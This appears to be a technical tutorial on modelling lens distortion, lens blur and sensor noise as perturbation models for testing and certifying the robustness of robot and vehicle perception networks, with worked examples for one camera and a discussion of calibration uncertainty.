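# Modelling lens distortion, motion blur and sensor noise for robustness analysis of perception systems

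## From scene to network input: what a perturbation model describes

Robustness analysis of a perception system is the study of how its output changes when the sensor data change for reasons unrelated to the scene. The system's core is a learned perception model that turns sensor data into labels, boxes, positions or actions. On a robot, car or aircraft, the lens, exposure, readout circuit and software each alter the image before it reaches the model. The same person in the same corridor can appear sharp in one frame, smeared in the next and grainy in dim light. Testing a model against such changes, or proving anything about it, requires first describing the changes mathematically and measuring how large they get.

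Much robotics work leaves this step out. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a sensor simulator, argues that general-purpose robot simulators treat cameras as ideal devices in good light, without the noise and motion blur that dominate real measurements.

Every worked example from here on uses the same camera, mounted on a mobile robot and recording 30 frames a second at 1280 by 720 pixels. Its focal length is 800 pixels, so with an ideal lens, a point at angle a from the optical axis lands 800 · tan(a) pixels from the image centre. The field of view is about 77 by 48 degrees, and one pixel near the centre covers 0.07 degrees, or 12.5 millimetres on a wall 10 metres away. Frames are 33.3 milliseconds apart, so no exposure can last longer than that.

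### One frame, step by step

*Modeling Cameras for Autonomous Vehicle and Robot Simulation* (Elmquist and Negrut, 2021) divides a camera into its optics, its image sensor and its image signal processor, which is the hardware and software that turns sensor readings into a colour picture.

Light from the person passes through the lens first. Lens distortion shifts image points, so a straight door frame looks curved. The lens also blurs the image slightly, focuses different colours at slightly different places and darkens the corners. A bright lamp in view can cause patches of light across the frame, which Elmquist and Negrut flag as a problem for object detection because nothing in the scene corresponds to them. Software can correct some of this, but with side effects, such as amplified noise in the corners it brightens.

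The sensor then collects light for the exposure time, and anything that moves during that time leaves a smear. Sensors with a rolling shutter read the image row by row, so different rows show different moments, and the door frame appears to lean when the robot turns. Once a pixel reaches its full-well capacity, the most charge it can hold, extra light doesn't change its reading.

Photons arrive at random, which produces shot noise: a pixel that expects 100 photons will typically be off by about 10. During readout the electronics add read noise, heat adds a false signal, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. What comes out is the raw image. Jungerman and colleagues compress most of the story so far into one line:

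I = Γ( min( ∫ φ dt, FWC ) + N )

Here φ is the light that reaches the pixel, and the integral adds it up over the exposure time. FWC is the full-well capacity, N is the noise, and Γ stands for everything that happens afterwards.

Each raw pixel usually records only one colour, so the processor interpolates the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). It also balances the colours against the lighting, removes noise and applies a tone curve. One common order, which *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) adopts, runs from white balance and clipping through denoising and demosaicing to colour conversion, tone mapping and JPEG compression. Real cameras vary, and manufacturers mostly keep their algorithms secret. Interpolation spreads one pixel's error over its neighbours, so the grain becomes coarser and the errors of nearby pixels become correlated.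 Elmquist and Negrut warn that the usual formula for raw noise, which treats each pixel separately, no longer describes the image after demosaicing. They also note that automatic exposure reacts a few frames late. A robot that drives out of a dark corridor into sunlight gets a short run of overexposed frames.

The example camera would produce 83 megabytes of uncompressed 8-bit colour a second, so most systems compress it and lose fine detail. Finally, software resizes the frame to the network's input size, which changes the magnitude of every earlier disturbance. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels to shrink the frame to 640 by 360 turns a one-pixel shift into a half-pixel shift. It would also halve the noise if the errors in the four pixels were independent, but demosaicing makes them correlated.

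### Raw and display-encoded values

Raw values are roughly proportional to light until the pixel is full, so doubling the exposure time roughly doubles the value. Values in a finished picture are not proportional to light. The standard display encoding, sRGB, gives shadows more of the 256 available levels than a linear scale would. On a scale where full white is 1, raising the light at a pixel from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the encoded value by 13 levels, while the same increase from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only about one.

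A disturbance therefore has to act on the right kind of value. Motion blur, for example, has to be computed from light intensities rather than sRGB levels. If a pixel receives light from a white wall for half the exposure and faces a black door frame for the other half, it collects half of full light, which sRGB encodes as level 188. A program that blurs the finished picture instead averages levels 0 and 255 to get 128, which represents only 22% of full light, so the simulated blur is much too dark.

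With noise, the error can decide the result of a test. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that steer a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They darkened the raw image, added noise, and then multiplied the brightness back up, much as a camera does when it raises its gain. One model, π0.5, completed 97% of its tasks on normal frames. When they cut the light to one thirty-second without adding noise or restoring brightness, it still completed 86%. With the same cut, noise added and brightness restored, it completed under 10%. Testing this model only by darkening finished frames would have made it look robust to low light. The noise levels are specific to this experiment and don't represent a particular camera, so on real hardware the collapse may come at a higher or lower light level.

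Tests on finished frames are still common. The robustness tests in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) apply five effects, including motion blur and fog, at ten severity levels to the rendered colour frame just before it reaches the model. This is easy to do and adequate for ranking models. But a severity level does not specify a physical setting such as exposure time, so it is hard to say whether a given robot will ever encounter level seven. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that editing a finished image cannot recover what the camera lost while forming it. If the sky has clipped to white, darkening the file gives flat grey, whereas a shorter exposure would have shown clouds. Among the alternatives, simulators model image formation but only approximately, and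 photographing printed images with real cameras introduces differences caused by the set-up itself.

### The perturbation model

A perturbation model is a function that takes a clean input x and some parameters θ and returns the disturbed input:

x' = T(x; θ)

The analyst either restricts θ to a range Θ, such as exposure from 1 to 10 milliseconds, or draws it from a probability distribution. When several causes act at once, T is a composition of functions, applied in the order that the light and the data follow.

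Even a "clean" photograph x has already been through a lens, an exposure and a processor, so any noise added to it comes on top of the noise it already contains. An analyst can instead start from a rendered scene, or can approximately reverse the colour processing, perturb the estimated raw image, and run the processing forwards again. Liu and colleagues used this reversal to get raw-like images from a simulator that outputs only finished colour images.

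The parameters differ in number and in how long their values stay fixed. Lens distortion needs a few coefficients, while noise needs a level and a random draw for each of the example camera's 921,600 pixels.

| Disturbance | Parameters in θ | How long one value lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Distortion coefficients | Months, or until something knocks the lens |
| Lens blur and corner shading | Blur width, brightness loss at the corners | Months, with some drift as temperature changes |
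| Motion blur | Exposure time, speed of camera and objects | About one frame |
| Shot noise and read noise | Gain, read noise level, one draw per pixel | One frame for the draws |
| Colour processing | White-balance gains, tone curve | Seconds |
| Compression | Quality setting | Often a whole recording |

### Three questions an analysis can ask

Given T and Θ, an analyst can ask how often the model fails on average, how badly it fails in the worst case, or whether failure can be ruled out. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, makes a related distinction between statistical, formal and empirical methods. ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods, and ISO/IEC (2025), a draft, covers statistical ones.

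An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The robot's exposure may take any value from 1 to 10 milliseconds, and its detector misses the person only between 6.1 and 6.2 milliseconds, because a smear of that length erases the stripes on the person's jacket.

To estimate how often the detector fails on average, the analyst draws many exposure times, runs the detector on each and counts the failures. If all exposures are equally likely, the failure rate is about 1.1%, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Formally, this is the probability that the output for T(x; θ) is wrong when θ is drawn from its distribution. The estimate is only as accurate as that distribution. For example, if the automatic exposure stays at 6.15 milliseconds all evening, the detector misses the person the whole time.

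To find out how badly a system fails in the worst case, the analyst searches for the θ in Θ that maximises the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The search returns a specific setting and a picture that can be inspected. A failure found this way is a fact about the model, but finding none is much weaker evidence, because a search that tests every half millisecond misses the gap at 6.1 ms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, likewise notes that the maximisation in training against worst cases is only approximate, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst loss.

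Ruling out failure requires a certificate, a proof that the output stays acceptable for every θ in Θ. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) defines an image classifier as robust for an image and a transformation if the label stays the same for all parameter values in the allowed domain. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can end with a proof, a counterexample or, as ISO/IEC allows, no conclusion. In this example, no sound verifier could certify the whole range from 1 to 10 milliseconds, but one might certify 1 to 6 and 6.3 to 10. Such a certificate holds for only one image and one T, and it doesn't cover real blur that looks different from T's blur.

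Researchers disagree about whether analysis of physical disturbances should address the worst case or the probability of failure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, ties worst-case analysis to security, where an attacker picks the input, and argues that safety in a benign environment only requires keeping the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training against worst cases overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), however, hold in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that regulated industries such as aviation need formal guarantees.

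The last column of the table partly settles this. Noise changes in every frame, and the single most damaging pattern of 921,600 errors will never occur in practice, so an average is the sensible measure. But a bent lens mount stays bent, and if the model cannot handle the new distortion, the problem affects every frame until somebody recalibrates the camera. An average over all possible lenses does not show how well the robot works with that one. For parameters that persist across frames, the worst case and the proof are probably worth the extra effort.

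### Why pixel-wise bounds fit badly

Much of the literature on robustness proofs omits T and limits how far each pixel may change independently. This pixel-wise bound, or l-infinity ball of radius ε, is the set of all images x' in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual requirement that every image in the ball must get the same label as x, and cites sensor noise as one reason for wanting it. The bound is attractive because it has only one parameter to choose and requires no knowledge of cameras.

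The model fits rounding perfectly, since rounding to 8 bits changes each value by at most half a level. It fits raw noise tolerably because noise affects each pixel separately, but the size of the noise depends on the pixel's brightness.

An ε-ball, which limits how much each pixel value can change, does not work for perturbations that move the image. Suppose a black door frame stands against a white wall and spans the full height of the view. If the robot turns by 0.07 degrees, the image shifts by one pixel. Along one edge of the door frame, 720 pixels change from 0 to 255, while pixels away from its edges stay the same. To include this tiny movement, ε must equal the full range of a pixel, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

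The idea also fails for a softer edge. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniform grey frame at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every image. If a network had certificates at ε = 0.5 for both a picture of a person and a picture of an empty corridor, it would have to label the grey frame both "person" and "empty". So no network that tells the two pictures apart can hold both certificates. Small balls, on the other hand, exclude too much. At ε = 8/255, a common choice in research, the ball excludes even a shift of one thirtieth of a pixel across the black-and-white edge.

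Kouvaros and Lomuscio found the same mismatch with a change in brightness, which moves nothing in the image. They brightened a handwritten digit and measured an l-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original, while a copy with random noise was at 16.02. The brightened digit should clearly keep its label, but they were less sure about the noisy one. Any l-infinity ball around the original that is large enough to contain the brightened digit also contains the noisy one.

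Durand and colleagues explain why this happens. The pictures that a moving camera can produce form a thin set inside the space of all images. Varying a single turning angle traces a curve through a space with 2.8 million dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a ball big enough to cover that curve also contains many pictures that no camera would record. The network has to get those right too, so the proof fails because of images the robot would never see. The researchers instead start with a range of camera angles and positions and work out which values each pixel can take within it. An engineer can measure this range on the machine but cannot measure ε. However, someone has to derive T for each physical cause and check it against the actual sensor.

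## Modelling lens distortion

Lens distortion is probably the easiest camera effect to describe, because it moves image points without changing their brightness, and a few parameters determine where each point goes. An ideal lens keeps straight lines straight. Brown (1972), in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 5)*, based a calibration method on this property by photographing plumb lines, measuring points along them, and attributing any systematic bend to distortion.

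### The radial and tangential model

Take a point's sideways and vertical distances from the optical axis and divide each by its depth. This gives its ideal coordinates x and y. With r² = x² + y², r is the tangent of the angle between the incoming ray and the axis. The Brown-Conrady model, which the open-source vision library OpenCV implements, moves the point to

x_d = x(1 + k1 r² + k2 r⁴ + k3 r⁶) + 2 p1 xy + p2(r² + 2x²)

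y_d = y(1 + k1 r² + k2 r⁴ + k3 r⁶) + p1(r² + 2y²) + 2 p2 xy

Multiplying by the focal length and adding the principal point, the pixel where the optical axis meets the sensor, gives the pixel position.

The k terms model radial distortion. A negative k1 pulls points towards the centre, so straight lines bulge outwards (barrel distortion), and a positive k1 pushes points away from it (pincushion distortion). The p terms model tangential distortion, which occurs when the lens is not parallel to the sensor. Leotta, Russell and Matrai (2022), in *On the Maximum Radius of Polynomial Lens Distortion*, note that tangential terms rarely matter because manufacturers now align lenses well.

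On the example camera, an ideal lens would put a corner point 734 pixels from the centre, where r = 0.918. With k1 = -0.30 and every other coefficient at zero, the point moves inwards by 800 · 0.30 · 0.918³, or about 186 pixels. If the calibrated k1 is wrong by 0.01, the predicted position of the corner shifts by about 6.2 pixels, but that of a point 160 pixels from the centre shifts by only 0.06 pixels. The error grows as the cube of the radius, so a point 4.6 times as far out has an error almost 100 times as large.

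| Ideal distance from centre (pixels) | Shift for k1 = -0.30 | Effect of a 0.01 error in k1, recorded frame | Same error after software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 640 | 123 | 4.1 | 9 to 10 |
| 734 (corner) | 186 | 6.2 | 21 to 35 |

The last column is larger because correction stretches the edges of the picture back out, which also stretches any error there. If the software uses -0.29 instead of -0.30, a point that belongs in the corner of the corrected frame ends up 21 pixels too close to the centre. If it uses -0.31, the point ends up 35 pixels too far out. On a wall facing the camera from 10 metres away, 21 pixels is 27 centimetres.

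### Fisheye lenses

Under the perspective rule for an ideal lens, a ray at angle θ from the optical axis lands at a distance r = f tan(θ) from the image centre, where f is the focal length. This distance goes to infinity as θ approaches 90 degrees, and Kannala and Brandt (2006) point out in *A Generic Camera Model and Calibration Method* that conventional distortion terms cannot remove the infinity. Lens designers therefore give fisheye lenses a different rule, most often r = fθ, with θ in radians. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a ray at 60 degrees lands 1,386 pixels from the centre under the perspective rule and 838 pixels under the fisheye rule. At 80 degrees, the distances are 4,537 and 1,117 pixels.

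Real lenses deviate from both rules, so Kannala and Brandt fit a polynomial in the angle:

r(θ) = k1θ + k2θ³ + k3θ⁵ + k4θ⁷ + k5θ⁹

Kannala and Brandt tested their polynomial model on five standard projection rules with a focal length of 200 pixels. With two terms, the error reached 12 pixels on the perspective curve, which was fitted out to 60 degrees, while five terms kept the error within 0.1 pixels on all five curves. OpenCV writes the same model as θ_d = θ(1 + k1θ² + k2θ⁴ + k3θ⁶ + k4θ⁸) and applies the focal length separately. The coefficients are easy to mix up because k1 multiplies θ in the original paper, θ³ in OpenCV's fisheye module, and r² in the Brown-Conrady model. Code that uses a value copied from one convention to another will run without an error message but model a different lens.

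The perspective model with radial terms suits most narrow and moderately wide lenses, including the one on the example camera. Lenses with a view close to 180 degrees need the fisheye model. For lenses in between, either may work. On two ordinary cameras, one with a wide-angle attachment, Kannala and Brandt's nine-parameter model left errors of 0.055 and 0.092 pixels, against 0.061 and 0.124 for a perspective model with four distortion terms. An analyst with a 110-degree lens could fit both models and keep the one that better predicts the corners in a calibration image not used in the fit.

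Both models assume that all rays pass through a single point. In a fisheye lens, that point moves along the optical axis as the ray's angle from the axis increases. Tezaur (2022), in *A New Non Central Model for Fisheye Calibration*, thinks this is one reason why another group's depth estimates started to break down for objects closer than 1.6 metres. The shift also affects calibration, because the calibration board has to be close to the camera to fill its view.

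### A lens the perception model never saw

People use "robust to lens distortion" for two different properties. One is that a model trained on ordinary cameras still works with a fisheye lens, which moves points by hundreds of pixels. The other is that a model still works when the software corrects for a familiar lens using slightly wrong coefficients, an error that moves most points by a few pixels at most. Good performance in one case is weak evidence of good performance in the other.

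Recent results on unfamiliar lenses are poor. *FUSEye* (2026) ran the detector YOLO26-x on WoodScape, a set of fisheye images from cars. The detector scored 0.148 on mAP50, a measure from 0 to 1 that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Small trainable modules with 222,480 parameters raised the score to 0.266, 84% of what retraining the whole network achieved. Full retraining therefore reached only about 0.32, so the unfamiliar lens accounts for much of the low original score, but the images are also hard.

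Detectors that place objects in 3D do even worse. *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) applied three models trained on images from ordinary cameras directly to fisheye images. Two had a mean average precision near zero, and the third reached 0.034. The camera layout changed along with the lens, so these low scores can't be attributed to distortion alone. *Fisheye3R* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism for networks that divide an image into patches: distortion changes the pattern inside each patch, so even a familiar scene produces unfamiliar features.

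Detectors can still lose accuracy on fisheye images that have been rectified, or warped back towards an ordinary view. In *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* (2025), two detectors lost over 12 points on the overall detection score even after rectification. The paper attributes much of this loss to resolution, because an object in its fisheye images covers only about 15% of the pixels it would cover in an ordinary image. This is geometrically plausible. To spread 180 degrees across the example camera's 1280 pixels, a lens that follows r = fθ needs a focal length of 407 pixels. This is about half the ordinary lens's 800, so a person in the middle of the view covers about a quarter as many pixels. To measure the effect of bending alone, an analyst should first shrink the clean images to the same pixel density as the fisheye images.

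Milder distortion can also matter, mostly through its effect on the whole image. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) simulated a small vehicle's wide-angle camera with no distortion, with a one-parameter lens model and with a calibrated radial model. They compared an object detector's response to each version with its response to real images. Across all the camera effects they tried, large-scale changes mattered far more than local artefacts such as noise, and they list lens distortion as a possible cause of large-scale change. Elmquist and Negrut also warn that a simulated camera without distortion shows the wrong amount of the scene at the edges of the image. A person may therefore appear in the simulated frame earlier or later than in the real one.

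### A known lens with a slightly wrong correction

Call the distortion function D, the lens's true coefficients θ and the coefficients in the software θ̂. To fill pixel u of the corrected frame, the software reads the recorded frame at D(u; θ̂). The content there came from a different ideal position, so the perturbation model is

x'(u) = x( D⁻¹( D(u; θ̂); θ ) )

When θ̂ equals θ, the image does not change. Testing with D alone would distort the image by the full 186 pixels and greatly overstate the distortion for a calibrated robot.

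Some systems feed the uncorrected image to the network and use the calibration only to calculate each pixel's viewing direction. A calibration error then does not change the image, so the analyst should perturb the calibration values given to the model. Most of the published evidence is of this kind, and most of it concerns the camera's position and angle (its extrinsic parameters) rather than its lens coefficients (part of its intrinsic parameters).

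Heat, vibration and stress in the mount all change these numbers. *MambaFusion* (2026) tested a detector that combines cameras with lidar by rotating the assumed camera pose and leaving the lidar unchanged. At 0.5 degrees, which the paper describes as realistic for vehicles in use, the detector kept 96.7% of its score, or 98.1% with a module that realigns the two sensors. This is fairly reassuring, since half a degree is 7 pixels at the centre of the example camera, but it depends on the lidar. *FlowCalib* (2026) compared four leading detectors and found that their performance fell little when the camera was misaligned and much more when the lidar was. The detectors locate objects mainly by lidar, a backup that camera-only systems lack.

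Stereo cameras measure depth from the small difference between two views, so they are much more sensitive to changes in the angle between the cameras. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) recorded the relative angles of two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car on the highway. These angles changed significantly from one frame to the next, whereas lens coefficients may hold for months. With two of the example cameras at that spacing, an object 50 metres away appears 19.2 pixels apart in the two views. A 0.07-degree twist changes this by one pixel, which moves the estimated distance to about 47.5 or 52.7 metres, depending on its direction.

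A knock can change a camera's calibration in a second as much as temperature does over a season, and the system may not report it. *Checkerboard No More* (2026) makes this point about robot arms and updates its estimate of the camera's pose with every frame. It uses the robot's point cloud, a set of 3D points that depends on the robot's shape, its joint angles and the camera's pose, whereas the robot's appearance also changes with the lighting and background. In tests that included someone shifting the camera by 24.3 centimetres, the method could usually follow such moves, but in two sequences it did not recover in the time available. The automatic monitor in *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) missed some of the errors introduced into the focal length and principal point of a camera paired with a lidar. An analyst should therefore not narrow the parameter range just because the robot has a monitor.

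Refocusing also changes distortion. Brown found moderate to severe variation when objects are within a few tens of focal lengths of the camera. Fryer and Brown confirmed the formula for this variation with more precise measurements in *Lens distortion for close-range photogrammetry* (1986). For a 4-millimetre lens, thirty focal lengths is 12 centimetres, so this matters for a camera on a gripper but hardly for one watching a corridor.

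In cars, the windshield also distorts the image. It is two curved sheets of glass with a plastic layer between them, and *Single View Distortion Correction using Semantic Guidance* (2019) lists its curvature, uneven thickness and not quite parallel surfaces as causes of distortion. A calibration done before the camera is mounted behind the glass misses these effects. *Modeling the Effects of Windshield Refraction for Camera Calibration* (2020) calls them surprisingly large and finds that traditional camera models cannot explain them. It fits the shape of the glass together with the camera, first as part of a sphere and then as a flexible spline surface. A robustness test can use a simpler equivalent, a coarse grid of measured shifts across the frame with smooth interpolation between them, since coefficients that depend mainly on distance from the centre can't describe a local ripple. The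 glass can also blur the image, and *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) warns about training on images from a roof camera and then deploying behind a windshield.

In *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 factors that can degrade an automotive camera's data. They modelled two that are always present and independent of each other, windshield distortion and obstruction of the view, and ran neural networks on the results. The performance loss from both together was not the sum of the separate losses, so the combined effect of windshield distortion and a dirty lens cannot be estimated by testing each alone and adding the losses.

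### From a calibration to a parameter range

A typical calibration photographs a flat board with known corners from many positions, then adjusts the camera parameters until the predicted corners match the detected ones. The standard estimate of the uncertainty is the covariance matrix

Σ = s² (JᵀJ)⁻¹

J holds the derivative of every corner's error with respect to every parameter, and s² is the mean squared error that remains after fitting, adjusted for the number of parameters. The square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the parameters. The off-diagonal entries show how the parameters' errors vary together, which matters a great deal for distortion coefficients.

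Leotta and colleagues fitted the same 35 calibration images with one, two and three radial coefficients. The two-coefficient fit gave k1 = -0.3767 and k2 = 0.1627, and the three-coefficient fit gave k1 = -0.3902, k2 = 0.2376 and k3 = -0.1109. Despite their different coefficients, the two fits agree to within a pixel on the example camera for a point at an ideal distance of 560 pixels. The change in k1 moves the point 3.7 pixels inwards, the change in k2 moves it 10.1 outwards and the new k3 moves it 7.3 back inwards. In the corner, the fits disagree by 18 pixels. *From Perspective to Fisheye Depth Estimation and Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) reports a related result for a network that estimated fisheye coefficients from images. The network's average error was 4% for k1 and 79% for k4, yet changing all the coefficients by their average errors made little visible difference to an example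 image.

Separate limits on each coefficient therefore give a range that is far too wide. Suppose (with invented numbers) that k1 has a standard deviation of 0.004 and k2 of 0.010, with a correlation of -0.95. The range that should contain the true pair 95% of the time is the ellipse

(θ - θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ - θ̂) ≤ 5.99

On the example camera, pairs inside this ellipse move the corner of the recorded frame by at most about 7 pixels, but the smallest rectangle around the ellipse includes pairs that move it by 19. A worst-case search over the rectangle will select those pairs, which the calibration has already ruled out. The 5.99 becomes 7.81 for three coefficients and 11.07 for five. Random lenses can instead be drawn as θ̂ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The focal length and principal point belong in θ too, since their errors also correlate with the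 distortion.

Calibration software doesn't always report the full covariance matrix, Σ. The routine in *Boxi* (2025), a sensor package for robots, reports only the diagonal, so a user would have to extract the rest from the solver. *Calibration Wizard* (2018) uses Σ to compute an uncertainty for every pixel and plots the result as a map, which is a helpful way to inspect the full matrix.

Σ is often too small. Hagemann, Knorr and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring bias and uncertainty in camera calibration*, calibrated real cameras many times from different subsets of images, and the results varied more than the formula predicted. The formula assumes that the lens model is right and the only errors are random ones in the detected corners. A slightly bent board or a missing distortion term breaks this assumption. In simulation, the formula worked well until the researchers fitted a lens model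 that was too simple.

Their remedy is the bootstrap. Given 40 calibration images, for example, each bootstrap sample consists of 40 images drawn at random with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. They calibrate on a few hundred such samples and compute the covariance of the results. In their tests, including those with real cameras, this stayed close to the true error. They also check for systematic error without taking new pictures. They divide the board into groups of four neighbouring corners and fit the position of each group separately. If the remaining error drops by more than the extra freedom explains, something in the model or the board is wrong.

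A bootstrap reuses the images from one session, so it cannot show drift. Measuring drift requires repeating the whole calibration with the camera cold and warm, before and after a week of driving, and after refocusing. The number and placement of the boards should stay the same, because *Object level footprint uncertainty quantification in infrastructure based sensing* (2023) notes that both directly affect the spread of the estimates. The covariance across these sessions already includes the error of each calibration, so the bootstrap covariance does not need to be added. Five or six sessions give only a rough estimate of the covariance, and with fewer sessions than parameters the matrix isn't invertible. It is then better to compare the calibrations in pixels, by computing where each one places a grid of points and using the largest differences. Hagemann and colleagues make such comparisons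 after allowing for a small rotation of the camera, since a shifted principal point looks almost the same as a slight turn of the camera. That allowance is sensible for a detector working on single images but not for a stereo pair, where a small rotation causes significant errors.

### Warping the image and its labels

To simulate distortion, a program should compute, for each pixel of the output, the position in the clean image that it came from. Mapping clean pixels to distorted positions instead leaves holes in the output. Computing the source position requires D⁻¹, which has no convenient formula when the model has several coefficients, but a few steps of Newton's method find the position numerically.

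The source position usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates, which changes the image in ways unrelated to the lens. Averaging neighbouring pixels turns one-pixel stripes grey and weakens noise, which is one reason to add simulated noise after the warp. Where the distortion shrinks the picture, interpolation skips pixels. With k1 = -0.30, the corner of the clean frame shrinks to about a quarter of its length in the radial direction, so the program should average over the skipped pixels or start from a larger image. Running the perception model on an image warped out and back with identical coefficients provides a control, because any accuracy the model loses there comes from resampling.

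Barrel distortion also pulls the edges of the clean image into the frame. With k1 = -0.30, a clean image from the example camera shrinks until it covers only 70% of the frame, leaving 123 black columns on each side of the middle row. A real camera would show more of the corridor in the black areas. If the clean image comes from a renderer, the analyst can render a wider view. For a lens with the two-coefficient fit above, that view would have to measure about 1,640 by 920 pixels at the same focal length. If the source is an existing photograph, the analyst can crop the clean and warped versions to the area where both have content, but the test then omits the outermost part of the image, where distortion is strongest.

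Labels must be warped with the image. Applying D to a labelled point gives its new position. Moving only the corners of a box is not enough, because the sides bend. For example, a doorway at the right edge of the example camera's frame is 160 pixels wide and 640 tall. After the warp it is 112 pixels wide at its widest, but a box drawn around its four moved corners cuts off 31 of those pixels. The safe method is to warp the object's outline or mask and draw a new box around it. Masks should take the value of the nearest pixel, since averaging class 1 and class 3 gives class 2, which may be "bicycle". 3D position labels do not change.

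### Signs of a bad distortion model

Beyond some radius, a polynomial can turn around, so that points further out in the scene land closer to the centre. Leotta and colleagues call this folding, and they found it in 30% of the lens models in Lensfun, a database that photo-editing software relies on. The model is usable only while the slope stays positive:

1 + 3k1r² + 5k2r⁴ + 7k3r⁶ > 0

With k1 alone, the limit is r = 1/√(-3k1). For k1 = -0.30 this is 1.05, or 843 pixels from the centre in ideal coordinates, which distortion moves to 562 pixels. The example sensor extends 640 pixels to each side, so no real lens that fills it has k1 = -0.30 as its only distortion coefficient. That coefficient alone is adequate for calculating how a given point moves, but a simulation needs at least k2 as well.

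OpenCV's documentation advises treating a calibration that folds as a failure. The check should cover every coefficient set that a test draws, because when k3 is positive, a tiny change in the coefficients can move the fold from infinity to the middle of the image. Leotta and colleagues made three fits to one camera, and the first and third fold inside the image while the second never folds.

Black borders alone can lower accuracy. If accuracy falls as k1 becomes more negative, a tester can paste the same black border onto the undistorted image and run the model again. If accuracy falls by nearly as much, the distortion test has mostly measured the effect of black borders, which no real lens produces in this way.

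A calibration is unreliable at radii where it had no data. Kannala and Brandt suspected that their most flexible model had partly fitted measurement errors when the data came from a single image in which the board did not reach every corner. If the outermost detected board corner was 500 pixels from the centre, the distortion over the remaining 234 pixels is extrapolated, and a test that depends on objects there needs new calibration images first. Coefficients chosen because the image looked suitably distorted also lack supporting data. A k1 of 1 moves the example camera's corner outwards by 619 pixels, and a perception model that fails on such an image may still work with every lens used in practice.

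## Modelling blur, colour fringing and shading from the lens

Even after software has corrected the distortion, a lens never focuses a point of light to a perfect point. The small patch of light it makes instead is the point spread function, or PSF. A blur kernel k holds the PSF as a grid of weights, one for each nearby pixel. Where the PSF stays the same across a region of the image, the blurred region is a convolution:

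x'(u) = Σ k(v) · x(u − v)

The sum runs over all offsets v in the kernel. The blur replaces each point with a copy of the kernel, scaled by the point's brightness. The kernel's weights sum to one because blur spreads light without adding or removing any.

### The shapes a lens gives to a point

When a lens is out of focus, the cone of light from a point meets the sensor as a disk. Its diameter in pixels is roughly

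c = f · A · |1/d − 1/s|

where f is the focal length in pixels, A the width of the aperture, d the distance to the object and s the distance at which the lens focuses. Suppose the example camera has 3-micrometre pixels, which makes its focal length 2.4 millimetres, and an f/2 aperture 1.2 millimetres wide. If it focuses far away, a point 1 metre from the lens becomes a disk about 1 pixel wide, and a point at 30 centimetres becomes one of 3.2 pixels. Objects beyond a certain distance therefore all look about equally sharp. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, put that distance at several metres for automotive lenses and ignore depth. That is reasonable for a camera watching a corridor but not for one on a gripper.

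Other lens faults blur a point into different shapes. Spherical aberration surrounds a bright core with a halo, because rays through the rim of the lens focus at a different distance from rays through the middle. Coma gives the point a tail like a comet's. Astigmatism focuses detail in two perpendicular directions at different distances, so vertical edges may be sharp where horizontal ones are blurred.

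Chromatic aberration arises because glass bends blue light more than red, so each colour channel needs its own kernel. In an example from *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), realistic kernels put reddish and bluish fringes on a flower's white petals, while a disk kernel of similar size leaves them white.

In a well-centred lens, coma and astigmatism vanish in the middle of the image and grow towards the corners. Simulating a whole frame therefore requires kernels for different positions, with smooth blending between them.

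### Building a kernel from the wavefront

A perfect lens would turn the light from a point into a spherical wave that converges on one spot. The wavefront error W is the distance by which the real wave runs ahead of or behind that sphere as it leaves the lens. It depends on the position in the circular opening, with ρ running from 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim and φ giving the direction. Optical engineers write W as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials Z:

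W(ρ, φ) = λ · Σ A_i · Z_i(ρ, φ)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and each coefficient A_i sets the amount of one aberration in wavelengths.

| Aberration | Zernike polynomial | Shape of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2ρ² − 1 | Disk |
| Astigmatism | ρ² cos 2φ | Cross, or a line when combined with defocus |
| Coma | (3ρ³ − 2ρ) cos φ | Comet |
| Spherical | 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1 | Core with a halo |
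| Trefoil | ρ³ cos 3φ | Three-pointed star |

A Fourier transform F then gives the PSF:

h = | F{ P · exp(−2πi · W / λ) } |²

P is 1 inside the opening and 0 outside. The program repeats the calculation for each colour, adds up the result over each sensor pixel, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. The PSF can contain detail much finer than a pixel, so *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) computes it on a grid five times finer than the sensor's before shrinking it.

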